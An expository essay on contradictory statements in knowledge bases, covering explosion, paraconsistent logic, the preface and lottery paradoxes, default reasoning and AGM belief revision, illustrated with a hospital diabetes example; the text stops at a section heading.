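# Contradictory statements in knowledge bases: whether to permit them, and how to reason when sources conflict

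## What is a contradiction in a knowledge base, and why does it matter?

A knowledge base is a store of statements, both facts and rules, from which a computer program can draw conclusions. A hospital's patient records become a knowledge base when someone adds rules, such as "anyone with type 1 diabetes has diabetes", and a program that applies them. The statements usually come from many sources (people, documents, databases, other programs). Because sources disagree, the knowledge base eventually becomes inconsistent, meaning that its statements cannot all be true together.

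In classical logic, the kind that university courses nearly always teach, a contradiction is more than a minor nuisance because the damage spreads beyond the conclusions that depend on the mistaken entry. Any statement follows from a contradiction, that is, from a statement together with its negation. Logicians call this rule explosion. A program that applied it strictly could use two conflicting entries about one patient's diagnosis to derive any conclusion about every other patient in the hospital.

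Shapiro (1987), in *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, lists several ordinary causes of contradictions: two informants disagree, one informant gives different answers at different times, the situation changes, or somebody makes a typing error. An old entry can also remain beside the newer one that should have replaced it. Some of these conflicts disappear once the entries include a date or a unit. Rules can also conflict, as when one regulation requires a person to do something and another forbids it. Some contradictions are useful. Carnielli and Testa, in *Paraconsistent Logics for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the example of tax fraud, where an investigator hopes to find a contradiction in a suspect's statements.

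Graham Priest, Koji Tanaka and Zach Weber point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised April 2026) that no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood. Even after someone checks a large knowledge base and deletes the contradictions they find, others may remain, and a classical program could draw conclusions from them without any warning.

### Models and logical consequence

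Explaining why explosion holds requires an exact definition of "follows from". The section *5.1 Propositions* of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence gives the standard one. An interpretation is an assignment of true or false to each basic statement, and it represents one way the world could be. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes every statement in the knowledge base true. A statement is a logical consequence of the knowledge base if it is true in every model of it.

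A program can't determine which model of a consistent knowledge base matches the real world, but if the stored statements are true, any statement that holds in all the models also holds in the real world. An inconsistent knowledge base has no models. Since there is no model in which a statement could be false, every statement counts by default as true in every model, and so does its negation. A theory in which every statement is derivable is called trivial, and it is useless because it can't be used to distinguish true statements from false ones.

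A contradictory knowledge base entails every statement, which has practical consequences. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an equivalent definition of entailment, in which a knowledge base entails a statement exactly when adding the statement's negation leaves no model. Many theorem-proving programs work this way. They add the negation of whatever the user asked about and search for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains one, the search can succeed for any question.

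### The diabetes example

Suppose three sources supply facts about one patient. The clinic records type 1 diabetes (T1), the laboratory records type 2 (T2), and a registry records blood group O (O). All three share these rules, where D stands for "the patient has diabetes":

- not T1 or not T2 (nobody has both types);
- not T1 or D (anyone with type 1 has diabetes);
- not T2 or D (anyone with type 2 has diabetes).

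The rules are assumptions made for this example. "Or" here means "at least one of the two". In classical logic, "not T1 or D" means the same as "if T1, then D".

T1 and T2 conflict only when combined with the rule that nobody has both types, which programmers call an integrity constraint. No source has denied what another stated, and the clinic never recorded "not T2". Removing T1, T2 or the rule leaves a set of statements that has a model, but the full set has none. Four basic statements allow sixteen interpretations. Only four of those make both T1 and T2 true, and all four break the rule.

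A knowledge base can avoid inconsistency by using a language that cannot express it. Poole and Mackworth, in *5.6 Proving by Contradiction*, describe a simple rule language, definite clauses, that cannot state integrity constraints. Every knowledge base in that language is consistent, because marking every basic statement true always satisfies all the rules. This is hardly an improvement, since a program given the diabetes facts in that language would report that the patient has both type 1 and type 2 without flagging a conflict.

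A human reader of the full example would probably doubt the type of diabetes but accept D and O. D follows from both the clinic's diagnosis and the laboratory's, and O concerns blood group, which has nothing to do with the dispute. Classical logic lets us derive D and O, but it also lets us derive "not D" and "not O".

### Lewis's argument

Redefining consequence so that a knowledge base without models entails nothing looks inadequate as a way to avoid this, because of an argument the American logician C. I. Lewis gave in *Symbolic Logic*, his 1932 book with C. H. Langford. The argument reaches explosion through small steps that most people accept individually. Suppose A, and also not A. Since A is true, "A or B" is true, whatever B may be. But A is also false, so B must be true.

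The idea is much older than Lewis. Pereira, Haeusler and Nascimento (2024), in *Disjunctive Syllogism without Ex falso*, quote a twelfth-century version attributed to William of Soissons, which starts from Socrates being both a man and not a man, and concludes that he is a stone. In the diabetes example, with S for "the patient is a stone", the derivation runs:

1. T1 (from the clinic).
2. T2 (from the laboratory).
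3. Not T1 or not T2 (shared rule).
4. Not T2 (from 1 and 3).
5. T2 or S (from 2).
6. S (from 4 and 5).

Line 5 uses addition, the inference from A to "A or B", where B can be any statement. Lines 4 and 6 use disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. The derivation works whatever S means. If S is "not O", a disagreement about diabetes lets a reasoner contradict the registry's entry, which nobody disputed.

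A defender of classical logic can reply that the data are at fault. An inference is valid if true premises never lead to a false conclusion, and explosion meets this standard because contradictory premises are never all true. This reply is hard to dispute as a point about truth, but it doesn't help a program that has to answer questions now from data that are partly wrong.

### Which step could be refused?

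Stopping the derivation means giving up something that looked harmless, and the usual candidate is disjunctive syllogism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* concludes too quickly from Lewis's argument that this rule must be invalid if explosion is, since it assumes that everything else in the argument stays. There is still a reasonable case against the rule. Line 5 was acceptable only because T2 was, yet line 6 relies on line 5 while treating T2 as false. Ruling out one half of an "or" supports the other half only if the first half is not also true, and an inconsistent knowledge base may record it as both true and false. Plumwood, in *Some False Laws of Logic*, argues that the rule is false regardless of its role in explosion.

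The diabetes example shows the drawback of dropping disjunctive syllogism. O still follows, because it is stored outright, but D no longer follows by the obvious route, because getting from T1 and "not T1 or D" to D is itself a disjunctive syllogism. A logician who drops the rule needs another way to write "if T1, then D", and much of the work on relevant logic, which requires a real connection between premises and conclusion, goes into providing one.

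Dropping addition works better in this case. With disjunctive syllogism as the only rule of inference, the six statements yield D, "not T1" and "not T2" but nothing further, so the program never reaches the conclusion about the stone. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), which sets out a way of representing conflicting legal and moral norms in machine-readable web data, takes this approach. But addition is also useful. Suppose the hospital has a rule that anyone with type 1 or type 2 diabetes needs a yearly eye examination. To apply it to a patient with only T1 on file, the program needs addition to derive "T1 or T2" from T1.

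A less obvious option is to keep both rules and restrict how they combine. Pereira and colleagues discuss a proposal by the logician Neil Tennant under which, roughly, no step may take apart an "or" that the previous step put together. Lines 5 and 6 are then allowed separately but not in sequence. Awkwardly, a program can then no longer treat a derived statement like a stored one, because whether it may use "T2 or S" depends on how the program obtained it.

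Another inference is adjunction, which combines the separate statements A and B into the single statement "A and B". Line 6 needs two premises together, one that depends on the laboratory's statement and one that depends on the clinic's. A program that never combines information from the two sources therefore cannot derive line 6.

A logic can block Lewis's famous argument and still allow explosion. Mares and Paoli (2019), in *C.I. Lewis, E.J. Nelson, and the Modern Origins of Connexive Logic*, reconstruct an earlier argument of his, from 1918, that uses neither addition nor disjunctive syllogism. It starts from simplification, the rule that "A and B" entails A, so "A and not B" entails A. It then applies antilogism, the principle that if two statements together entail a third, then the first and the negation of the third together entail the negation of the second. Therefore "A and not A"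 entails "not not B", which is B. Lewis's student E. J. Nelson responded by rejecting simplification, a rule that few people would think to question. A logic's designer therefore has to check every route to explosion.

### Paraconsistent logic and true contradictions

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, meaning that not everything follows from a contradiction. Because the definition requires only this, it covers systems with very little in common, including ones built on each of the refusals above. Many of them even keep "not both A and not A" as a law.

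People often confuse this with dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The usual candidate is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not, and not true if it is. Paraconsistency is a property of a system of inference, while dialetheism is a claim about what is true, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most paraconsistent logics are not dialetheic. The dependence runs mostly the other way. Dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true and that plenty of other statements are not, so they can hardly accept explosion. (Philosophers have disputed even that, and some argue that paraconsistency leads to dialetheism in the end.)

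The distinction matters for knowledge bases because it answers the objection that using a paraconsistent reasoner means believing contradictions. A hospital that installs one need not believe that a patient has both types of diabetes. It can assume that one diagnosis is wrong and still want the program to give sensible answers until somebody finds out which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this attitude weak paraconsistency and compares its supporters to doctors or mechanics.

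### Four meanings of "permit"

Much of the argument over whether a knowledge base should permit contradictions comes from people using "permit" in different senses. They may mean storing contradictory statements, inferring from them, returning them as answers, or acting on them.

Storing a contradiction is the mildest way to permit it. The clinic's entry and the laboratory's entry both stay on file. A program that only looks up entries cannot trigger explosion, which requires inference. Brachman and Levesque distinguish explicit knowledge, the stored sentences, from implicit knowledge, which is whatever those sentences entail. Two conflicting diagnoses leave the explicit knowledge intact, but under classical logic they entail every sentence, which makes the implicit knowledge useless.

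When a system runs its inference rules with both contradictory entries present, its conclusions depend heavily on the choice of logic. Shapiro describes systems that can label a statement "both" when one informant has affirmed it and another has denied it. He treats the label as a sign of a problem that somebody still has to resolve. Until then, the logic should keep the problem from "polluting the database with every possible conclusion".

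Designers must decide separately what to show the user. If a doctor asks which type of diabetes the patient has, the program could return both diagnoses with their sources named, "type 1 or type 2", a warning, or nothing. If the doctor asks only whether the patient has diabetes, the program could reasonably answer yes. A designer might let the program reason from conflicting entries but never show a contradictory answer. A designer could also reasonably have the program show the doctor both entries and draw no conclusions from either.

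Contradictions are hardest to tolerate when a program has to act on what it knows. In a medical example from Brachman and Levesque, a patient is allergic to one medicine, and anybody allergic to that medicine is also allergic to a second. Nobody has recorded the second allergy, so the program has to infer it to avoid approving the second medicine. If the program uses classical logic and also holds the conflicting diabetes entries, it can derive both that the patient is allergic to every medicine in the pharmacy and that the patient is allergic to none. Even with a reasoner that avoids this, a pharmacist who keeps both diagnoses on file must still choose whether to dispense a dose.

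One can coherently permit some kinds of contradiction and forbid others. Carnielli and Testa report a proposal by Allard Tamminga under which information may be contradictory but the beliefs an agent extracts from it must be consistent. An engineer who insists on keeping every source's statement and a doctor who insists on one diagnosis before treatment could both accept that arrangement, though they would still have to agree on how to extract the beliefs.

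## Can it be rational to hold contradictory beliefs?

Tamminga's proposal lets stored information conflict but requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued against requiring consistency, even though it seems a minimal demand on a rational person. The best-known counterexample involves an ordinary, careful author.

### The preface paradox

Authors often thank their colleagues in a preface and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some go further and admit that there are errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes a 1952 mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder that does this. Wilder was right, too: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. Makinson's argument runs as follows:

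1. The author believes each statement in the book and has good grounds for each.
2. Readers found errors in the author's earlier books, although the author had believed every statement in those as well. The author therefore has good grounds to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false.
3. "At least one statement in the book is false" means the same as "the statements in the book are not all true".
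4. The statements in the book, together with the statement that they are not all true, cannot all be true.

So the author seems to be rational while holding beliefs that cannot all be true, and while knowing this.

Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the author should expect about three errors. Even with 69 such claims, at least one error would be more likely than not. To be 99% sure of the whole book, the author would need to reduce the chance of error in each claim to about 1 in 30,000, and no historian checks facts to that standard.

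A knowledge base can get into the same position. Suppose a hospital stores 300 diagnoses and an auditor, knowing the usual error rate, adds the entry "at least one of these is wrong". The entry is sensible, but it makes the whole set inconsistent. From it and any 299 of the diagnoses, a program using classical logic can derive that the remaining one is wrong.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author must change some of them to have a rational set, but he didn't say which ones. His later view was more permissive. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) concludes that inconsistent belief can be rational and offers criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set.

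### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961. A lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 99%. Then it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through ticket 100. If beliefs can always be combined, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose. But it is also rational to believe that one will win, and combining these two beliefs gives a contradiction.

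The lottery is easier to resist than the preface because it depends on the assumption that a high probability is enough for belief. Someone could say that before the draw a ticket holder should believe only that the ticket will *probably* lose. This reply isn't much help with the preface, because the author looked up each claim in the archives and believes it for that reason. Makinson's argument uses no threshold. Kyburg's 99% rule would not let the author believe the preface, because the probability of at least one error in the book's 300 claims is only 95%. The book would need 459 claims to reach 99%.

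### Giving up adjunction, or giving up belief

Kyburg rejected adjunction for beliefs, the principle that rational beliefs can always be combined. On his view, a rational person never believes a single statement that cannot be true, but may hold many beliefs that cannot all be true together. This fits the numbers well, since the author is entitled to believe each claim, at 99% probability, but not their conjunction, at 5%.

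Rejecting adjunction also restricts more reasoning than it seems to. "If A, then if B, then A and B" is a truth of classical logic. Anyone who believes it, and who may always infer the second half of a believed "if ... then" statement from a belief in the first half, can get from separate beliefs in A and B to a belief in "A and B" in two steps. Rejecting adjunction therefore means restricting inferences from two separate beliefs in general. In the diabetes example, deriving D takes both the clinic's entry and the rule that anyone with type 1 has diabetes. A program that could never use two entries together could do little more than store and retrieve them.

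The better version of this reply keeps such inferences but tracks how much uncertainty they add. The philosopher Hartry Field has proposed a principle of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains in terms of uncertainty (one minus the degree of belief). A conclusion should be no more uncertain than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Two premises at 99% therefore support a conclusion at 98% or more, which is good enough for most purposes. With 300 premises at 99%, the uncertainties add up to 3. Since uncertainty can't exceed 1, the principle then doesn't require any confidence in the conclusion. Makinson's later paper similarly restores conjunction in part, as a "lossy" rule.

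The paradox disappears if we replace all-or-nothing beliefs with degrees of confidence, because the author can consistently have 99% confidence in each claim and 5% in all of them together. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, objects that finite creatures cannot reason this way except in special cases, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. The diabetes example has four basic statements and sixteen interpretations, so a full assignment of probabilities takes fifteen numbers (the last one is whatever makes the total 1). For 300 basic statements, it takes about 2 × 10^90. Assuming independence greatly reduces this number, but facts about patients are not independent, and the rules in a knowledge base exist to connect them.

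Numbers also leave out information. Minsky (1974) wrote in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it." A doctor who sees "type 1: 50%" cannot tell whether two good sources disagree or nobody has run a test. Probability explains the author's state of mind very well, but it doesn't settle how to handle stored statements that have no probabilities attached.

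### Are preface writers inconsistent at all?

The remaining reply is that rational beliefs are consistent and the author's beliefs don't conflict. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, imagines a historian, Jennifer, finishing a series of lectures based on her book. A Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance because she believes all her claims and so must believe that she has made no errors. The objection is absurd, and Jennifer can reasonably answer that she never claimed to be free of error and sees nothing to retract. Clarke thinks this is a better answer than "yes, my beliefs are inconsistent, but rationally so". He argues that the context changes between the preface and the body of the book. When Jennifer writes the preface, she considers possibilities of error that she set aside when she wrote the chapters, so the beliefs she expresses in the two places don't contradict each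 other.

Simon Evnine and Sherrilyn Roush defend the author differently, by treating the preface as a belief about the author's beliefs rather than about history. Jennifer may think that something she believes is false without having an accurate list of what she believes. Clarke points out that the inconsistency returns if Jennifer also believes that a certain list contains all her claims and that a belief is false exactly when its content is false. A program can usually print such a list, though a person might not have one.

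Clarke's own reply survives that objection, but it is harder to apply to a knowledge base. Jennifer's audience knows from the setting which possibilities she is ignoring. The auditor's entry and the 300 diagnoses are in the same store, and a program that applies its rules to all of them will find the inconsistency whatever the auditor had in mind. If the beliefs are consistent only because their contexts differ, somebody has to record those contexts.

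### How far the preface argument goes

Even if the preface paradox shows that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, it gives no reason to accept both p and not p. The author's beliefs are jointly inconsistent, but no claim in the book is the negation of another. If the claims are independent, removing any one of them, or the preface, leaves a consistent set.

Nobody should have any confidence in a contradiction, so its uncertainty is 1. The rule about uncertainties therefore implies that if a set of statements entails a contradiction, the uncertainties of its members must add up to at least 1. A hundred beliefs about losing tickets can divide that total into 1% each, which is why every one of them can be so well supported. When the set contains only p and not p, the two must share the same total, so at least one of them can be no more than 50% likely.

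If it is certain that nobody has both types, the probabilities of T1 and T2 cannot add up to more than 1, so a doctor cannot have strong grounds for both diagnoses. The example of the humble author is a decent defence of keeping a large store of well-supported entries that probably contains a mistake somewhere, but it does not justify believing both diagnoses.

One variant challenges this distinction. Roy Sorensen describes a logic student who has to pick out a hundred truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each of the hundred answers but, being modest, also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, that answer is a contradiction. If they are all right, the modest belief is itself a contradiction, because it denies a logical truth. Either way, the student believes a single statement that could not be true. But the student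 cannot tell which statement it is, and would drop it on finding out. The case shows that a careful person can believe a contradiction by mistake, but it does not give anyone a reason to accept one.

Critics have also asked why people try to solve paradoxes if joint inconsistency is acceptable, since a paradox is usually a few plausible statements that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread thinly over a large body of statements but irritating when it is concentrated in a few. The arithmetic above supports this, because four jointly inconsistent statements cannot all be more than 75% likely, so at least one of them has a real problem and there is some hope of finding it.

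### A program that remembers its guesses

In 1986 the computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that programs that reason by default would end up in the author's position. A default conclusion is one drawn because nothing known rules it out. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, breaks the standard example into steps:

1. The program learns that Tweety is a bird.
2. It checks that it has no information implying that Tweety cannot fly. Perlis calls this step an oracle, because in general no procedure can carry it out reliably.
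3. It applies a default rule: if something is a bird and is not known to be flightless, then, tentatively, it flies.
4. It drops the word "tentatively" and concludes that Tweety flies. Perlis calls this the jump.
5. It learns that Tweety is an ostrich and that ostriches do not fly, so it concludes that Tweety does not fly.
6. It withdraws the earlier conclusion and marks Tweety as an atypical bird. Perlis calls this the fix.

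The conflict between steps 4 and 5 lasts only until the fix, but Perlis's main argument concerns a conflict that is harder to remove. After a few such fixes, a program ought to learn that its default conclusions are sometimes wrong. Perlis calls a reasoner Socratic if it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it currently holds is false. He calls it recollective if it can list all its past default conclusions and knows which of them it has withdrawn. He then proves that no reasoner can be Socratic, recollective and consistent. A recollective reasoner can list the default conclusions it still holds, and if it is also Socratic, it believes that at least one item on that list is false. But it also believes every item on the list, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

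David Israel argued in 1980 that merely believing "some of my beliefs are false" makes a reasoner inconsistent. Perlis shows that the reasoner must also believe it has a complete list of the beliefs in question. Evnine defends authors on the grounds that they lack this further belief, but a program that keeps records has it.

Perlis's example is a zookeeper with a written record of 1,000 birds, each noted as healthy and able to fly. The zookeeper would defend each entry but grants that some are wrong. Perlis tried adding such an admission to three formal systems for default reasoning then current, with poor results. In John McCarthy's system, adding "some bird does not fly" prevents the program from concluding that Tweety flies, since Tweety might be that bird. In Raymond Reiter's, a program that goes through the birds one at a time concludes that each flies until it reaches the last, which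 it then has to identify as the one that doesn't, only because it came last.

An obvious reply is that programs shouldn't draw unqualified conclusions from defaults. Jane Terry Nutter argued that they should store default conclusions as tentative. "Tentatively, Tweety flies" doesn't contradict "Tweety does not fly", and a thousand tentative entries are consistent with the statement that one of them is wrong.

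To answer this, Perlis counts a statement as a belief if the agent is willing to use it as a step in working out what to do. Someone who walks to where they parked their car without checking the bus times is relying on the car being there, even if they admit it could be gone. If they also check the bus times, they believe only that the car is probably there. By this test, a program that labels a conclusion "tentative" but plans as if it were true still believes it.

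He illustrates the problem with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so one default suggests that Nixon was a pacifist and the other that he was not. Recording some evidence for each conclusion is not contradictory, but no sensible plan could rely on both. Even a reasoner that stores both conclusions as tentative must therefore detect that they conflict without those qualifications, so that it can avoid using them in the same plan.

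So Nutter's proposal keeps the store consistent, but the conflict reappears when somebody acts. How much harm it does depends on the plan. The zookeeper keeps every cage shut because each bird can probably fly, and worries that the vet is late because some of the birds are probably ill. These responses don't interfere with each other. But opening the roof to save the birds from a fire would be a bad plan, because it would depend on all 1,000 being able to fly. For Nixon, or for a patient with two recorded types of diabetes, a plan runs into trouble if it relies on just two statements.

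### The cost of enforcing consistency

Minsky had taken a stronger position twelve years before Perlis. In the last section of his memo on "frames", which are data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, he denied that consistency is "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He cared instead about how a system handles a conflict, learns from its mistakes and turns away from suspected inconsistencies. He called the preoccupation with consistency "incredibly destructive" to people building models of the mind.

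Minsky's best example is nearness. It seems right that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. But applying this rule without limit makes everything near everything else. People apply it for a step or two and then stop, and Minsky complained that logical systems had no natural way to represent advice about when to stop. He also told of a famous mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who replied that he would not take that step.

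This is a good argument for controlling inference but a weaker one against consistency. The nearness rule is false as a general statement, and a designer could replace it with a weaker one, though Minsky doubted that anyone had found a satisfactory replacement. He also conflates consistency with proving only truths, at one point explaining "consistent" as meaning that no false statement can be proved. A consistent system can prove falsehoods, as long as they don't contradict each other. A program that applies classical logic also needs a procedure for turning away from an inconsistency, and the memo gives none. But Minsky was right that a system that can't operate until someone removes every conflict will never operate on realistic knowledge.

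Harman argues that the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions, because a person who discovers a conflict may see no easy way to remove it and may lack the time to work out the best one. He thinks that such a person should sometimes put up with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated, and that most people should treat paradoxes this way. Giving up enough beliefs to be safe from all inconsistency might mean giving up far too many. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, adds that checking all one's beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable, so it is not normally rational to put much effort into trying.

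Inconsistency can still do harm. A hospital that finds two conflicting diagnoses for one patient should stay open while it resolves them, but it shouldn't ignore the conflict, and resolving it matters more if the patient is due for treatment tomorrow. Keeping a contradiction isolated also takes some mechanism, such as the separate compartments of belief described by the philosopher David Lewis.

### The case for a consistency norm

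The simplest argument for consistency is that beliefs aim at truth and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Clarke defends consistency but calls this motivation shallow, and he uses a game from the philosopher Richard Foley to show why. Ten cups stand on a table, and you know that exactly nine of them cover a pea. You guess "pea" or "no pea" for each cup, winning a dollar for each right answer and paying a dollar for each wrong one. Guessing "pea" every time guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. To be consistent with what you know, you would have to guess "no pea" for exactly one cup. That earns $10 if you pick the right cup and $6 if you don't, for an average of $6.40, which is less than the inconsistent guesses earn.

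Clarke's deeper concern is that if a rational person may be inconsistent, it is unclear why they can't dismiss any argument they dislike. A valid argument puts pressure on us because accepting its premises while denying its conclusion is inconsistent. Adding up the uncertainty in the premises partly answers this concern, since three well-supported premises leave little room to deny the conclusion, while 300 leave a lot. This reasoning still doesn't permit anyone to accept both p and not p.

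The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency is a separate requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the problem with believing both p and not p is that the evidence fails to support at least one of them. Dropping the better-supported belief would restore consistency, but it would be no improvement. (Critics reply that Kolodny assumes the same evidence can never permit believing p and also permit believing not p instead, and that misleading evidence about one's own evidence is a problem for his view.) His point applies to databases too. A program that deleted the laboratory's entry at random would make the diabetes example consistent, but nobody would learn anything about the patient.

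### What follows and what to believe

Much of this dispute depends on separating logic from reasoning. Logic, as Harman uses the word, concerns which statements follow from which. Reasoning is the process of changing one's beliefs, which can mean dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. If you believe A and "if A, then B", B follows logically, but that doesn't mean you should believe it. B may be absurd, in which case you should give up one of the premises, or it may be too trivial to be worth remembering.

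This makes explosion less troubling. Even if every statement follows from two conflicting diagnoses, a doctor does not have to believe that the patient is a stone. But a program that automatically stores or reports whatever it derives can end up with such conclusions, because its designer has used a theory of what follows as a policy on what to accept.

Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, applies Harman's distinction. Beall is a dialetheist, and his logic lacks disjunctive syllogism, so T1 and "not T1 or D" do not yield D by themselves. They yield only that either D or "T1 and not T1" is true. Logic does not settle which, but a rule of rational belief, "reject contradictions", normally settles it in favour of D. Beall thinks this rule can have exceptions, but that they are rare. On his account, people who think they reached D by logic alone were also relying on their refusal to believe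 a contradiction.

Applied to the full diabetes example, the method gives a sensible answer about D. Suppose the hospital accepts all the entries and rules. If D were simply false, "not T1" and "not T2" would both have to hold alongside T1 and T2, making two contradictions, but the conflicting diagnoses require only one. A reasoner who accepts no more contradictions than the data require can therefore accept D. The same method doesn't choose between the diagnoses. In Beall's logic, the entries and the rule that nobody has both types still imply that at least one of T1 and T2 holds together with its negation, so anyone who rejects every contradiction has to stop accepting an entry or the rule.

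Beall keeps one strict link between logic and belief, which is that it is irrational to accept some premises while rejecting what follows from them. The preface author does this by accepting every claim in the book and rejecting their conjunction. Either the author is irrational or the rule needs an exception for long lists of uncertain premises. The exception seems better, because small doubts about each claim add up, but it would not cover the doctor with two diagnoses.

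## What is gained and lost by removing contradictions?

Suppose a hospital won't accept contradictory diagnoses, and the laboratory reports type 2 diabetes when the knowledge base already holds the clinic's diagnosis of type 1. The program can refuse the new report, accept it and give up something older, or record what each conclusion depends on so that it can withdraw the right ones when an entry turns out to be wrong. The choice affects what the hospital believes about the patient.

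### Refusing the update

A program can enforce an integrity constraint by rejecting any new statement that would violate it. With T1 on file, the rule that nobody has both types blocks T2. The knowledge base then holds T1 and O, derives D, and can answer every question with ordinary logic. If the laboratory had reported first, the knowledge base would hold T2 instead of T1, so the recorded diagnosis depends on which department reports first.

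The main advantage is that errors are caught early. A technician who typed the wrong patient number finds out while the sample is still on the bench. Checking simple rules also takes little computation. If every constraint held before the update, the program needs to check only those that the new entry could break. Here, it looks up whether this patient already has T1.

*Don't go gaga with GIGO* (2024) points out that hardly any real database is ever perfectly consistent, although the theory of integrity checking assumes that it always is. The paper treats this mismatch as one reason why people neglect integrity checking in practice. Checking an inconsistent database is still useful, since a constraint can stop an update from adding a new violation even if old ones remain elsewhere.

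### Giving up an older belief

Belief revision accepts the new report and removes enough earlier beliefs to avoid contradicting it. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents beliefs by a set K that contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of a set A.

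Expansion, K + p, adds a statement p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough else that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the result consistent. Writing ¬ for "not", the six basic postulates for revision are:

- Closure: K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p). The new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: p ∈ K ∗ p. The new statement is in the new set.
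- Inclusion: K ∗ p ⊆ K + p. Revision adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p together with the old beliefs.
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p. If p conflicts with nothing, nothing goes.
- Consistency: if p is consistent, so is K ∗ p.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q. Wording makes no difference.

A revision usually contracts K first so that it no longer implies ¬p, then adds p, so that K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. For the contraction, the program finds the largest parts of K that don't imply ¬p, selects the ones most worth keeping, and retains what they have in common. An operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when some such selection produces it, so the postulates don't determine which selection to make. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the statements with the least explanatory power, which would usually mean keeping general laws and dropping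 single facts. In the hospital's case, this favours keeping the rules over keeping either diagnosis.

The AGM postulates don't even guarantee that a program will keep the blood group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a program can satisfy them while discarding all of K whenever a new statement contradicts it, keeping only that statement and its consequences. A hospital using this policy would lose O on learning of T2. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information, and a designer would want them.

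### Closed theories and finite bases

A closed set K is infinite, and most of its statements are not worth keeping. If K contains ¬T2, it also contains "¬T2 or Z" and "¬T2 or not Z" for every statement Z. A contraction that gives up as little as possible has to keep at least one of these for each Z. When the program then adds T2, it can derive either Z or its negation by disjunctive syllogism. The hospital's records would then imply that the patient is left-handed, or that the patient is not, even though the only new information was about diabetes. AGM therefore usually keeps only the statements shared by several of the largest subsets of K that don't imply ¬T2.

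A belief base avoids much of this by storing only the statements that somebody entered. Conclusions disappear when the statements supporting them are removed. In the diabetes example, the base starts with T1, O and the three rules, and then T2 arrives. T1 and the rule that nobody has both types together imply ¬T2, so the hospital must remove one of them to accept T2. If it protects its rules, it drops T1. D remains a conclusion because T2 also implies it. The hospital now believes T2, D and O, and denies T1. Had the reports arrived in the opposite order, it would believe T1, D and O, and deny T2.

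Two bases with the same consequences can end up with different consequences after the same new information is added. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe separately believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. They agree about everything until they learn that the party opposes the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Some theorists reject this sensitivity to how beliefs are written down. *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes a version of the AGM postulates for finite bases in which logically equivalent bases must give the same result. The sensitivity seems useful for a knowledge base, because it matters whether the claim about Ms. Smith's vote came from an interview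 or from a rule about party discipline.

Belief bases also give better results when someone removes a belief and later puts it back. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learn that it is a novel, and stop believing that she had any child. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. AGM's most debated postulate, Recovery, requires K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so restoring "she had a child" also restores the son and the daughter. This happens because the closed set contained "if she had a child, she had a son" as a consequence of "she had a son", and contraction kept that conditional. A base that lists only the son and the daughter doesn't contain the conditional, so restoring "she had a child" doesn't bring them back.

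A base can also recover from inconsistency. Its original entries remain listed, so a program can restore consistency by removing the lowest-priority ones. In classical logic, the only inconsistent set closed under logical consequence contains every statement in the language, so a program can't tell from it which entries caused the contradiction.

### When the newest report wins

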